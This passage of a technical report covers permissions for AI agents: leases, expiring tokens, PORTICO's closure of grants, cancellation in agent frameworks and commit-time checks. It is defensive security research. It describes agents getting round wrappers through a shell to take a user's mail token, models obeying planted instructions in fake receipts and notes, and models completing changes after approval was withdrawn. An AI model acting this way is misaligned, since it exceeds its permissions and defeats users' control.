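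The guarantee depends on the compiler, the library and the trusted model. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues say that a proof for safe mode as a whole is still to come. They also exclude timing, which a program could use to leak a secret one bit at a time. TACIT's server has one tool that lists the identifiers of all active sessions and another that runs code in the session with a given identifier. If several agents shared a server, the server would have to check which agent had opened each session, as with handles.

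### Checks below the tools

Agent libOS puts its permission checks below the level of individual tools. Zhang is concerned about agents that change as they work by loading new instructions, writing tools and starting child processes. If each tool contained its own permission check, an agent that wrote a tool could choose what that tool checks.

The runtime therefore checks permissions in its primitives, the functions that touch a file, a repository or a remote service. Tools that the agent writes can reach the runtime only through a single function, which leads to the same primitives as the built-in tools. Before a primitive acts, the calling process must have a capability for that operation on that object. The operation must also fall within the limits set for the current task, satisfy a fixed policy or get a person's approval, and fit the budget. A user's approval cannot make up for a missing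 capability. If data is leaving the system, the runtime separately checks whether the recipient may have it.

Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks against the runtime and against three simpler arrangements:

| Arrangement | Tasks that stayed safe | Unauthorised effects, out of all effects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool wrapper | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |
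| Limits by category of tool | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |

Asking for confirmation let through as many unauthorised effects as not asking. The full runtime let none through even when Zhang removed its approval step, so in these tasks the other checks were enough to block them. Removing the separation between processes' memory let two through, and letting child processes start without reduced rights let one through.

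These figures are weak evidence of how Agent libOS compares with wrappers in actual use. Zhang deliberately made the three alternatives simple and says they show the effect of leaving parts out. The tests also used scripts in place of a model, so they measure whether the runtime blocks a bad call, not how often an agent would make one. Another 12 runs used a live model, always in the same configuration, for tasks in software maintenance, a customer portal, research and data analysis. Every run was safe and completed its task.

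Agent libOS authorises each registered remote operation separately and labels the data that comes back so that it can control where the data goes next. It is not a membrane, but it does show that a membrane should sit next to the resource, underneath every tool that could reach it.

### Tools that go around the wrapper

Every arrangement in this section depends on complete mediation, the condition that every use of a resource passes through the component that checks it. A harness can easily break this condition, because it offers the model many tools and somebody may have wrapped only one of them.

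A general shell weakens this protection the most. Suppose Alice's agent runs on her laptop, where it reaches her mailbox through a membrane and has a shell for everything else. Her mail program keeps its login token in a file. The agent can use the shell to read the file, send the token to the mail company with a one-line command, and download all her messages. These requests don't pass through the membrane, so revoking it at four o'clock doesn't stop them. Even without bad intentions, an agent that gets the error "revoked" before finishing its job may look for another way to read the mail.

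Other tools open the same gap:

- A code interpreter for ordinary Python can read files and open network connections, which makes it a shell under another name.
- A browser in which Alice is logged in can open her mailbox as a web page.
- A second tool server may have its own token for the same account. A calendar assistant, for instance, may have asked for permission to read mail.
- A tool server that runs on Alice's laptop is itself a program with her rights. MCP doesn't confine it, as Zhang points out.

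Restricting the shell to a list of approved commands gives limited protection, because some commands can run other programs. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that external commands escape Scala's guarantee, and recommend permitting only specific safe ones, such as `git diff` and `sbt`. But Git can run an external program to compare files if a repository's configuration names one, and `sbt`, a build tool for Scala, runs build files that are themselves programs. An agent that can edit those files can run any program through either command.

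Zhang uses Git as a case study because its command line accepts so many options, hooks and helper programs that a filter on the arguments will miss some. Agent libOS instead gives the model a set of narrow operations, such as inspecting changes or pushing to a remote repository that is already configured, and none of them accepts arbitrary arguments or addresses. It disables hooks and external comparison programs, and refuses to start if the configuration calls for certain other programs. Zhang warns that an agent with separate permission to run an interpreter can still start Git from there, with all the user's rights.

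Many agents, especially coding agents, can't do their work without a shell. Alice can give hers one inside a container or a virtual machine that has none of her credentials, only the files the job needs, and no network connection except to the tool server. The agent can then run any command there, but it can reach her mailbox only through a handle. Odersky and colleagues regard such sandboxes as a complement to their own checks. Unlike a sandbox, a compiler that tracks capabilities can detect that an agent is reading a private file with one permitted operation and sending its contents to a cloud model with another.

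The container must not share Alice's home folder, browser profile or password store, though people often share these for convenience. Running the agent on a machine where she has never logged in is safer.

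## Grants that end by themselves

A revoker works only if somebody uses it. At four o'clock Alice may forget, her phone may be out of battery, or the network may lose her message, and in each case the agent keeps her mailbox. She can avoid this by making a grant that ends without any action from her. There are four ways to do it:

| The grant ends | For Alice's meeting | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
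| At a clock time | At four o'clock | The agent finishes at half past two and keeps access for another ninety minutes, or a participant answers at ten past four |
| After a number of uses | After ten replies | The agent needs only nine, and the tenth stays available for ever |
| At a closure event, a trusted signal that the work is done | When the calendar shows that everyone has accepted | One participant never answers, so the signal never comes |
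| When nobody renews it | Five minutes after the last renewal | A program goes on renewing it long after the meeting |

Alice can combine these, because a forwarder can test several conditions before each call. If she limits the number of uses, one component has to keep the count, since two mail servers that check the same token separately would allow ten replies each. The service also has to recognise repeated requests. Otherwise, if the connection drops just after a reply goes out, the harness will probably try again, and the participant will get the same email twice while the agent loses two uses.

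### Leases

A lease is a grant that lapses unless somebody renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) uses the idea to keep workstations' copies of files up to date with the originals on a central server. If a lease lasts ten seconds, for example, the server lets nobody change the file during that time without the workstation's approval. The workstation can reuse its copy for those ten seconds, and then has to check with the server again.

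If somebody installs a new version of the file, the server asks every leaseholder to approve the change. A workstation that has crashed can't answer, so the server waits for its lease to run out, which takes ten seconds at most.

The server knows that the lease is over even though it has heard nothing from the workstation. A caretaker gives Alice no such certainty. If her message to the revoker goes astray, the agent's access continues, whereas with a lease the same silence ends it. Adding a lease to the caretaker takes only a few lines:

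```js
function makeLease(target, ms) {
  let expires = performance.now() + ms;
  const live = () => target !== null && performance.now() < expires;
  const forwarder = {
    send(verb, ...args) {
      if (!live()) throw new Error("lease over");
      return target[verb](...args);
    }
  };
  const lessor = {
    renew() { if (live()) expires = performance.now() + ms; },
    revoke() { target = null; }
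  };
  return { forwarder, lessor };
}
```

Alice could cover a whole mailbox by putting the same test where `makeMembrane` checks its `revoked` switch, so that access to every message and attachment expires along with access to the mailbox. She must also keep `lessor` away from the harness, because if the agent's own software can call `renew` on a timer, the lease lasts as long as a plain reference would. A scheduler that Alice controls could renew the lease for as long as the job is open.

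Gray and Cheriton's workstations enforced their own leases by no longer using their copies once the leases expired. That is reasonable when the system's designers also wrote the workstations' software. An agent's harness may be faulty or hostile, so the expiry check belongs on the mailbox's side, where `makeLease` puts it.

Leases also depend on clocks. In the file system, a server clock that runs fast or a workstation clock that runs slow causes errors, because the lease expires on the server while the workstation is still relying on it. The opposite faults only cause extra checks. Gray and Cheriton point out that the two clocks needn't agree on the time of day if the server sends the lease as a duration and the clocks run at nearly the same speed. The code above similarly measures elapsed time, so changing the computer's clock doesn't lengthen the lease. On some systems that timer stops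 while the computer sleeps, so it is better to run it on a server than on a laptop.

Longer leases mean fewer checks, but extending them soon brings little further benefit. If a workstation reads a file *R* times a second and the lease lasts *t* seconds, one check covers the read that prompted it and about *Rt* later reads, so the number of checks falls by a factor of 1 + *Rt*. At the 0.864 reads a second that Gray and Cheriton measured, a ten-second lease cuts the checks to about a tenth. The server's total traffic was then only 4.5% higher than it would have been with leases that never ended. The measurements came from one workstation recompiling a program, so other workloads would give different figures.

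### How long a cancelled token keeps working

With `makeLease`, Alice can still cut the agent off early, because the forwarder checks her switch on every call. Many services keep the switch in one place and the check in another. An issuer, such as a company's login server, signs a token that contains an expiry time. The mail service checks the signature and the time without contacting the issuer, which saves a network request on every call and lets the service keep working when the issuer is down. But if Alice asks the issuer to cancel the grant, the cancellation doesn't reach the mail service, and the issuer can only refuse to sign another token.

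Suppose a token lasts for a time *L* and Alice cancels the grant at a time *r* after the token was issued. The agent's access then outlasts her decision by at most

*L* − *r* + *ε*

where *ε* is the clock error, the most by which the mail service's clock can lag behind the issuer's. If she cancels at a random moment, *r* averages *L*/2, so apart from clock error the access lasts for another *L*/2 on average. The price of a short lifetime is more renewals. If *N* agents each renew as their token expires, the issuer handles *N*/*L* renewals a second. For 1,200 agents:

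| | Two-hour tokens | Five-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longest access after cancellation | 2 hours, plus clock error | 5 minutes, plus clock error |
| Average access after cancellation | 1 hour | 2.5 minutes |
| Renewals | one every 6 seconds | 4 a second |

An agent that makes a call every five seconds could make 720 calls in that average hour, or 30 in two and a half minutes. Halving the lifetime halves the average overrun and doubles the number of renewals. Shortening the lifetime further stops being worthwhile once it is close to the clock error. If the clocks can differ by thirty seconds, a five-minute token can last five and a half minutes, and a ten-second token can last forty seconds.

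Four renewals a second is a light load for a server. Outages are the bigger problem. If every agent waits until the last moment to renew, an issuer failure cuts off four agents a second and all 1,200 within five minutes. With two-hour tokens, a five-minute outage would cut off only about 50. If agents with five-minute tokens renew when half the lifetime is left, they can keep working through a two-and-a-half-minute outage. This doubles the load to eight renewals a second. It also raises the average overrun from half the lifetime to three-quarters, or three minutes and 45 seconds, because the token in use always has at least half its lifetime left when Alice cancels.

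The mail service could instead check every call with the issuer. Cancellation would then take effect at the next call, but the same 1,200 agents would cause 240 checks a second instead of four renewals. Alice could reserve these checks for operations she can't undo, such as sending mail, and let reading rely on the five-minute token.

### Lifetimes in designs for agents

Several recent designs make the lifetime part of the permission itself. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, define a tool capability as a list of five items. With values for Alice's meeting, it might look like this:

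| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool | `reply` |
| Allowed parameters | the meeting thread |
| Scope: read, write or execute | write |
| Time-to-live | 5 minutes |
| Signature of the issuing authority | the mail company's |

Before each call, the system checks that the agent holds a valid capability for the tool, that the arguments are among the allowed parameters, that the operation is within the scope, and that the time-to-live hasn't run out. The list has no starting time, so a real token would have to include its time of issue or expiry for anyone to tell when five minutes are up. Acharya and Gupta have not implemented or tested the design. None of the four checks queries the issuer, so the arithmetic above would apply to a service that made only these checks.

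*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) requires every capability to have a finite lifetime. A long job therefore needs a controller that grants access again at intervals and records each grant. An agent that passes a capability on may shorten its lifetime but not lengthen it. The design enforces this by checking at each use that every grant in the chain is still in force. Comparing only the lengths of the two lifetimes would not be enough, because a program that received access for ten minutes could pass it on in the ninth minute for another ten, and the second grant would outlive the first.

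Renewal needs an upper limit as well, or a forgotten job could keep renewing its access for months. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's design on Cloudflare's blog, gives each task a maximum lifetime that renewal cannot extend, and checks the task's original limits again at each renewal. In one example, an agent that compares two ledgers every night gets ten minutes to do it. Alice could similarly use five-minute leases that cannot be renewed past four o'clock. A crash would then end the agent's access within five minutes, and even without a crash the agent could not keep it all evening.

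### Signals that the work is done

A time limit takes no account of whether the agent still needs the access. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure the excess by counting, at each step of a task, the permissions an agent could use but doesn't need for that step. Take a job in which the agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, with one permission for each step:

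- If the agent gets all three permissions at the start and keeps them, it has two too many at every step, for a total of six.
- If it gets each permission when it first needs it and keeps it, it has none too many at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, for a total of three.
- If each permission ends with its step, the total is zero.

Granting access late halves the excess here, from six to three, but all of that saving comes from permissions the agent hasn't needed yet. The remaining three come from permissions it has finished with, as did three of the original six. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern across 12 scripted workflows. The average excess fell from 26 to 13, but in both cases 13 came from permissions the agent had finished with, which only ending the grants removed.

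They also ran a small test with a language model, Qwen2 7B, which had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After the approved reply had gone out, a fake delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to send it in all 12 runs with a fake receipt. The message went out in all nine runs where the permission to send was still open, and in none of the three where the permission had ended with the sending step. The model completed its original task every time.

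The researchers had decided in advance what each step needed and when it ended, so this test left out the hard part. Also, none of the 12 workflows needs a permission twice, whereas Alice's agent may have to reply, wait for an answer and reply again. A working system needs a signal that a step is over, and that signal should come from a source that neither the model nor a stranger can imitate. An email saying "all agreed, thanks" is poor evidence because any participant or attacker can write one. An acceptance recorded in the calendar is better if the calendar checks who sent it.

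Reading something can also be a closure event. In Silverlock's ledger example, the agent may contact the payment processor until it fetches a confidential settlement report. The harness then closes the agent's routes to the processor and to vendor support before showing the report to the model. When the agent later finds an instruction in a planted note to attach the account history to a support case, it no longer has permission to open one. For Alice, opening the contract could end the agent's permission to write to anyone outside the meeting thread.

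### PORTICO, from contract to closure

Santos-Grueiro, whose term "lingering authority" appeared at the start of this report, built a system called PORTICO that ends a coding agent's grants at closure events. It sits between the model and its tools and checks every call. Its rules come from a task contract, which somebody writes before the agent starts. For the job of copying a timeout setting from one source file into a second, the contract says roughly this:

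```text
At the start:  read and write src/api.py and tests/test_api.py
On request:    read and write src/serialization.py
               read tests/test_serialization.py
Until:         tests pass, subtask complete, or phase ends
Never:         read notes/packaging.md, write requirements.txt,
               use the network
```

A run then goes like this:

1. The model sees handles for the first source file and its test. It can also ask PORTICO to run the tests.
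2. It tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. PORTICO refuses, and no request could change that, because the contract has no rule that would allow it.
3. It asks for access to `src/serialization.py`. The request matches a rule in the contract, so PORTICO opens a grant and makes a handle for each file it covers. The request doesn't read anything itself, and the model can use the handles from its next turn.
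4. The model reads and edits the file through its handle.
5. PORTICO runs the tests, and they pass. Before it considers the model's next request, it closes the grant and removes the handles from the list the model sees.
6. The model tries the old handle again, and PORTICO refuses.

Each handle belongs to one task and one epoch, the period when the grant is open. Closing the grant ends the epoch, so an old handle no longer works even if the model copied it into its notes. If the contract allows the same access again later, PORTICO opens a new grant with new handles, but only after a new event, such as a person's approval or the start of another phase. Santos-Grueiro also supplies the mechanism as an MCP server so that other coding agents can use it.

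PORTICO decides whether to open or close a grant based on the results of tests it launched, phase changes reported by the surrounding workflow software, and decisions by an authenticated person. Nothing the model writes can open or close a grant. A request from the model only selects one of the contract's rules, and PORTICO decides whether that rule applies. If the model says the subtask is complete, PORTICO logs the claim as untrusted text and leaves the grant unchanged.

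Refusing to let the model close a grant protects against a planted instruction that could persuade it to give up a file halfway through a change and leave the program broken. Giving up access can't add to the model's power, though, and Gray and Cheriton let workstations hand back leases early. A designer who worries more about leftover access than about sabotage might reasonably let the model close grants.

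The model can indirectly keep the grant open by leaving a bug in the code it writes for testing, though it can't fake a test result by describing one. In the example, the grant would still close at the end of the phase. A contract that relied only on passing tests would also need a time limit.

### What the tests of PORTICO found

To measure the effect of closure alone, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that starts with the same permissions and issues the same grants at the same turns, but never ends them. Both versions completed the task in 10 of 10 runs with Qwen3-Coder 30B, and neither broke the contract. After the point where PORTICO closes the grant, the agent tried to read the file again. PORTICO refused all 10 attempts, and the version without revocation allowed all 10.

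In six scripted cases, a program tried to write to a file using an old handle. PORTICO blocked every write, and the other version carried out all six. The result was the same in six more cases with the live model, which used a handle once and then received a planted instruction to use it again for a file, a Git repository or a network connection.

The two versions differ only in revocation, so revocation must explain the gap. The gap was also predictable from the design, because a system that never ends a grant keeps accepting its handles. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted writes as a check that the protocol works as specified, and says the live cases don't estimate how often an attack would succeed. The tests therefore show that closure works and that the grants served their purpose until then, but they don't measure how often a coding agent would return to a file it had finished with,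 or how much damage it would do there.

PORTICO also hides closed handles from the model, and another experiment tested whether this matters when the system would refuse them anyway. A version that enforced the same rules but showed the model a broad list of possible actions blocked 84 forbidden requests over 20 runs, while PORTICO blocked 67. In a different set of tasks, the broad-list version blocked 39 and PORTICO blocked 48. Neither version let a forbidden action through in either set. On this evidence, refusing closed handles provides the protection, and the benefit of hiding them is uncertain.

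The larger test sets compare PORTICO with common ways of limiting an agent. The static list permits the same tools and files for every task, and the sandbox confines the agent to its workspace and blocks sensitive files. "No grants" means PORTICO with only the permissions in force at the start. All figures are for Qwen3-Coder 30B, with five runs per scenario.

| | Full access | Static list | Sandbox | PORTICO, no grants | PORTICO |
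|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting forbidden files: runs with a violation | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary coding tasks: completed | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |
| Misleading or hostile context: completed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Misleading or hostile context: runs with a violation | 31% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

An agent with tight initial limits needs grants to complete many of the ordinary coding tasks, because they require a file outside the initial set. It completed about a fifth of the tasks without grants and 161 of 185 runs with them, which is still 19 fewer than with the static list.

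The zeros in these tests show only that PORTICO enforced the contract, because the scoring program used the same contract to decide what counted as a violation. An unwise contract would also have produced zeros. The results for old handles are more independent because the scorer used separate files that PORTICO never read.

Santos-Grueiro also tried three stronger models on three tasks each:

| Model | Completed with full access | Runs with a violation, full access | Completed with PORTICO | Completed without revocation |
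|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

No model broke the contract under PORTICO or under the version without revocation. Gemini completed fewer tasks with PORTICO than with full access, but it did equally badly when the grants never ended, so ending them wasn't the cause. Gemini and Claude stayed within the contract even with full access, so PORTICO had no violations to prevent for those two models. Three tasks are too few to say whether stronger models need this protection less.

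### Who writes the contract

PORTICO can only be as good as its contract. When Santos-Grueiro removed the rule for the second source file, the agent couldn't finish the timeout task. When he made the file available from the start, the agent no longer needed a grant, so there was nothing to close. When he added a rule for the packaging notes, which have nothing to do with the task, PORTICO let the agent read them.

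Writing a contract for each task would take longer than many of the tasks. Eight templates were enough for the 70 tasks in one collection, and they reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures that Santos-Grueiro had set aside to test them. But he designed both the tasks and the templates, and he did not measure how long a contract takes to write or review, or whether two people would write the same one.

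In Silverlock's design, people also write a template for each kind of task, and the system fills in the details for each run. It then removes anything that the person who started the task isn't allowed to do. The mail company could write a template for rescheduling a meeting, and Alice would only choose the thread and the finishing time, which is probably as much as most people would do.

The system's logs can help improve a template. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system proposes removing it, and if the same refusal keeps causing jobs to fail, it proposes adding a permission. A person has to approve the change, which applies only to later tasks. Silverlock warns against relying too heavily on the logs, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a permission that nobody has used for months may be needed to recover from a rare failure.

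### When a grant ends too early

Ending a grant on time requires predicting when the work will be over, and a wrong prediction can stop the work. In supplementary tests on real Python projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model, while the version that kept its grants for the whole task succeeded in all 42. None of PORTICO's runs broke a contract. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed a grant too soon or gave the agent no way to get it back, and to models that didn't request a new grant when they could have.

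An interrupted job can be worse than one that never started. If Alice's grant ends after the agent has proposed Thursday to two participants but before it has written to the third, someone may miss the meeting. Ending a grant when the tests pass is risky for the same reason. Programmers often tidy their code after the tests pass, and an agent trying to do the same would no longer have access to the file.

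Alice can make this less likely by ending the grant after a natural unit of work, such as when all the invitations have gone out. She can also end permissions separately. The agent's permission to reply to the thread might end when everyone has accepted, while its permission to read the thread lasts until four o'clock so that the agent can report back. Calls that the service has already accepted when the grant closes need their own rules.

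The agent also needs a way to continue. The error it receives should state that the grant has ended and how to request another, so that it doesn't look for a workaround. The new grant should cover only what is missing. Santos-Grueiro recommends reopening access through a trusted event, or widening the rule that was too narrow, rather than opening everything for the whole task.

But if every request goes to Alice, she will soon approve them without reading them. Silverlock compares this to Windows User Account Control, which asked people to confirm so many harmless actions that they stopped paying attention. Five-minute leases over two hours would mean asking her 24 times. Software should therefore handle renewals within the limits Alice has already set, and ask her only when the agent needs to go beyond them, for instance because a participant answered at ten past four.

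## Revoking a grant while work is under way

When Alice revokes a grant, the agent may already have a call on its way. Suppose she has put the caretaker from earlier in this report in front of her mailbox, and the mail company puts outgoing messages in a queue that a separate program empties:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:59:57 | The harness calls `reply`. The forwarder finds that `target` is still set and passes the call on. |
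| 3:59:58 | The mail server accepts the message and puts it in the queue. |
| 4:00:00 | Alice calls the revoker, which sets `target` to null. |
| 4:00:01 | The harness calls `reply` again and gets the error "revoked". |
| 4:00:04 | The queue program sends the first message. |

The caretaker worked correctly, without the race that Murray found, but it checked the grant seven seconds before the mail went out. If the agent had scheduled the message for Monday morning, the gap between checking and sending would have lasted all weekend. PORTICO, described in the previous section, avoids the problem by assuming that it handles one request at a time.

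A system that reports a grant as revoked may be claiming any of these things:

- It will accept no new calls under the grant.
- No call it has already accepted can still take effect.
- It has undone the effects of earlier calls.

When Alice revoked the grant, her caretaker blocked only new calls. She probably assumed that revoking it would also stop calls it had already accepted, and if she did so because the agent was writing something embarrassing, she may have hoped to get the earlier messages back.

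Testing any of this requires defining when an action takes effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) uses the commit point, after which the tool can't undo the action by itself. An email reaches that point when the server hands it off for delivery, so Alice's message took effect at 4:00:04.

### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Many developers would stop an agent with its framework's cancel function. Khan tested six open-source frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests were small programs that used no language model and recorded when an effect occurred relative to a cancellation, a timeout or a pause for approval.

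In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a worker thread could still cause its effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled, because cancelling stopped the wait for the thread but not the thread itself. Three of the frameworks stopped cleanly when Khan rewrote the tool as asynchronous code, which Python can interrupt. The JavaScript version of LangGraph let the effect through even with asynchronous code, because JavaScript can't interrupt a chain of promises. Whether cancelling a run stops an email can therefore depend on how the mail tool was written.

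Timeouts varied more. Some setups reported a timeout, but the effect still occurred afterward. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished and taken effect. OpenAI's SDK didn't allow a timeout on a tool that it couldn't interrupt, which is inconvenient for the programmer but not misleading.

Khan's main finding is that in all five of the frameworks that can pause for a person's decision before an action, another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause. A person who then clicked "reject" would be too late to stop that other action. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 effects scheduled alongside the pause took place during it, and none of the 694 effects scheduled for later did.

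These tests show that the gap exists, but not how often it matters. Live models triggered the approval leak in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks that Khan wrote for the purpose. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the leak didn't occur.

Moving to a sturdier workflow engine solves only part of this. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records completed steps so that a restart doesn't repeat them. Temporal prevented repeated effects, but a tool could still act after cancellation unless it regularly checked with the engine for a cancellation. Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that every effect has to pass through. It blocked all the measured violations, provided that no tool could bypass it, and added about a millisecond to each write.

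### What MCP and A2A promise about cancellation

A harness that reaches its tools over MCP can send a cancellation notice containing the number of the call to stop. The draft on the Model Context Protocol site describes this as optional. The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires both sides to handle a notice that arrives after the work is finished. It also describes the notices as "fire and forget" and advises servers to ignore those about calls they don't recognise or have already completed, so a harness that gets no reply can't tell whether the server stopped in time.

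The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), advises a server to stop work on a cancelled call but lets it continue if the call can't be cancelled. The revision also advises the harness to ignore any response that arrives after the cancellation. This would be bad advice for Alice, since that response might be the only sign that the mail went out. A harness should at least log the response.

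That revision had a separate command for cancelling long-running tasks, `tasks/cancel`, which returned the task's final state. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal *2663 tasks extension* would move tasks out of the core protocol into an extension. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes task cancellation in MCP as cooperative, meaning that the server moves towards a cancelled state, but this doesn't prove that every underlying effect has stopped.

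A2A, a protocol that agents use to hand tasks to one another, has a cancellation operation called `CancelTask`. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says that if the agent supports cancellation, a client that cancels a task should expect no more updates about it. An agent could meet that description by stopping its updates while still sending mail.

Neither protocol's cancellation gives Alice the assurance she wants about accepted calls. Cancellation can still prevent unnecessary work, but her harness has to treat it as a request and revoke the grant separately.

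### Checking the grant at the moment of the effect

The mail company can close the gap by having the program that sends the message check the grant when it sends the message. This program is the sink, the component that makes the effect durable. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this rule commit-time authorization. The sink must find at least one complete, current justification for the exact effect. It must do this in the same atomic step as the effect, so nothing can change between the check and the action.

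A justification can have five parts. For one of the agent's replies, the sink would check:

| Part | Question |
|---|---|
| Grant | Is Alice's permission still in force? |
| Premises | Are the facts it relied on still true? For example, is the contract still the version she read? |
| Dependencies | Have the steps that must come first finished? |
| Binding | Does the permission cover this exact message to these recipients? |
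| Eligibility | Is this branch of the agent's work still allowed to act? |

Every policy needs a grant and a binding, while the other parts depend on the kind of effect.

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that wants to change the status of a support ticket:

1. The ticket is at version 7, and approval 3 permits the change.
2. Somebody edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8.
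3. Approval 4 permits the change at version 8.
4. The approver revokes approval 4. Nobody has revoked approval 3.

Approval 3 is still in force but refers to an old version of the ticket. Approval 4 refers to the current version but is no longer in force. The agent should therefore not be able to make the change. A sink that checks the grant and the version separately will allow it:

```js
// Wrong: different approvals can pass the two tests
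approvals.some(a => a.live) &&
  approvals.some(a => a.version === ticket.version)

// Right: one approval must pass both
approvals.some(a => a.live && a.version === ticket.version)
```

Approval 3 passes only the first test and approval 4 passes only the second, so the incorrect check combines them into an approval that nobody gave. The correct check rejects both. It would accept an approval 5 that was in force for version 8, whatever had happened to the others.

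The mistake is easier to make when the facts come from different services. One service may sign a statement that a grant is in force, and another that version 8 is current. Both statements are genuine, but a program that collects them may not detect that they came from different approvals. Santos-Grueiro requires each statement to include the name of the approval it belongs to, and the sink rejects a bundle with mixed names. He checked by machine that this works in his model if the services issue accurate statements and never reuse a name. He found the mixing error only in cases he constructed himself, so it may be rare in practice.

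His implementation, COMMITGATE, is a program in front of the sink that collects the statements and picks a complete justification. Alice may revoke the grant after that, so the sink has to validate the authority again as it acts. A sink that does all the checks itself is equally safe, but COMMITGATE lets several services share the selection code and gives a clearer reason when evidence is missing.

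### When another company keeps the approvals

An atomic check is simple if the mail company stores both the grants and the messages, since one database transaction can cover both. If a separate service stores Alice's approvals, the mail company can check with that service and then send the message, but she may revoke her approval between the two steps.

Santos-Grueiro tested several ways to handle this on a ticket service with a separate approval service. The outcome was the same in all 15 runs of each combination:

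| Method | Approval revoked before the last check | Approval revoked after it |
|---|---|---|
| No check | change made | change made |
| Check that the ticket's version hasn't changed | change made | change made |
| Ask the approval service, then write | refused | change made |
| Single-use reservation | refused | refused |

Checking the version is a common way to stop two people from overwriting each other's work. It doesn't help here because revoking an approval leaves the ticket unchanged.

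A reservation is a short-lived permission for one exact effect. The approval service checks the approval and issues the reservation, and the ticket service uses it up in the same transaction as the change. In these tests, every revocation came before the approval service issued the reservation. If Alice revokes the approval afterwards, the reservation still works until it expires. Like a lease, it limits how long a revoked approval can still take effect, but doesn't make revocation immediate. If the reservation lasts for a time *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of the true time, the change can happen at most *τ* + 2*ε* after the approval service issued the reservation. For a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds.

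Very short reservations can expire before workers finish using them. In one test, when sixteen workers shared a single client process, hardly any finished within 100 milliseconds. More than 95% did when each worker had its own process and changed a different ticket. When all sixteen tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded, because its change gave the ticket a new version, which invalidated the other reservations.

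COMMITGATE itself added far less delay than sending an email or waiting for a language model. Compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy, it added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, and less than a millisecond on average to a complete operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

### Approvals that no longer fit

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about faults already fixed in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. Cursor, for example, showed the user a command but hid its arguments, and Claude Code could install the latest code from a branch when the user had approved a specific earlier version.

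In the other five, something changed after the approval. OpenClaw would run an approved script after somebody rewrote it, and carry out a queued action after the owner tightened the policy. Only the queued action matches Alice's situation, where somebody narrowed the permission after it was granted. The advisories are better evidence for checking exactly what an approval covers than for rechecking whether it is still in force. Thirteen of them concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common either fault is elsewhere.

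The approval feature in LangChain, a widely used agent framework, leaves a gap of the second kind. It shows a person the model's proposed action, waits for an answer, and then acts without checking whether anything has changed. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts during this wait in 23 runs with five models. LangChain made all 28 resulting writes on its own and none with COMMITGATE attached. The model couldn't have prevented these writes because it had no turn between the change and the action.

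In other cases the model does get a turn, so it might help to tell it. Santos-Grueiro gave the same five models 18 tasks and instructed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. He then withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on while the agent was working. Some runs gave no sign of this, some included a notice, and some offered a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task through an effect it no longer had permission to cause:

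| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests.

The design partly explains the figures without a signal. An agent could not see that somebody had withdrawn the approval, so any agent that finished the job did so without permission. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible to any agent that looked again, and the four models with complete results still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those.

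The notice worked well for the stronger models, while the status tool helped mainly GPT, the only model to use it regularly after a change. Alice's system should therefore tell the agent when it revokes a grant, without waiting for the agent to ask. But the system can't rely on the notice. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures in the notice column, the model had requested the preparation and the change together, before any notice could reach it.

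### Work left in other places

To check a request, the sink must be able to identify the grant it came from and determine whether that grant is still in force. After two hours, Alice's agent may have left behind unfinished work, such as a message in a queue, a timer in her calendar, or a token that another service obtained using the agent's own token. Cancelling the agent doesn't remove any of these.

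Zhu and Wang describe a case in which work can continue after all the usual signs suggest it has stopped. An agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The agent's owner then successfully cancels the task and revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process exits. Because the queue has already accepted the message, a remote worker can still pick it up and use the reservation.

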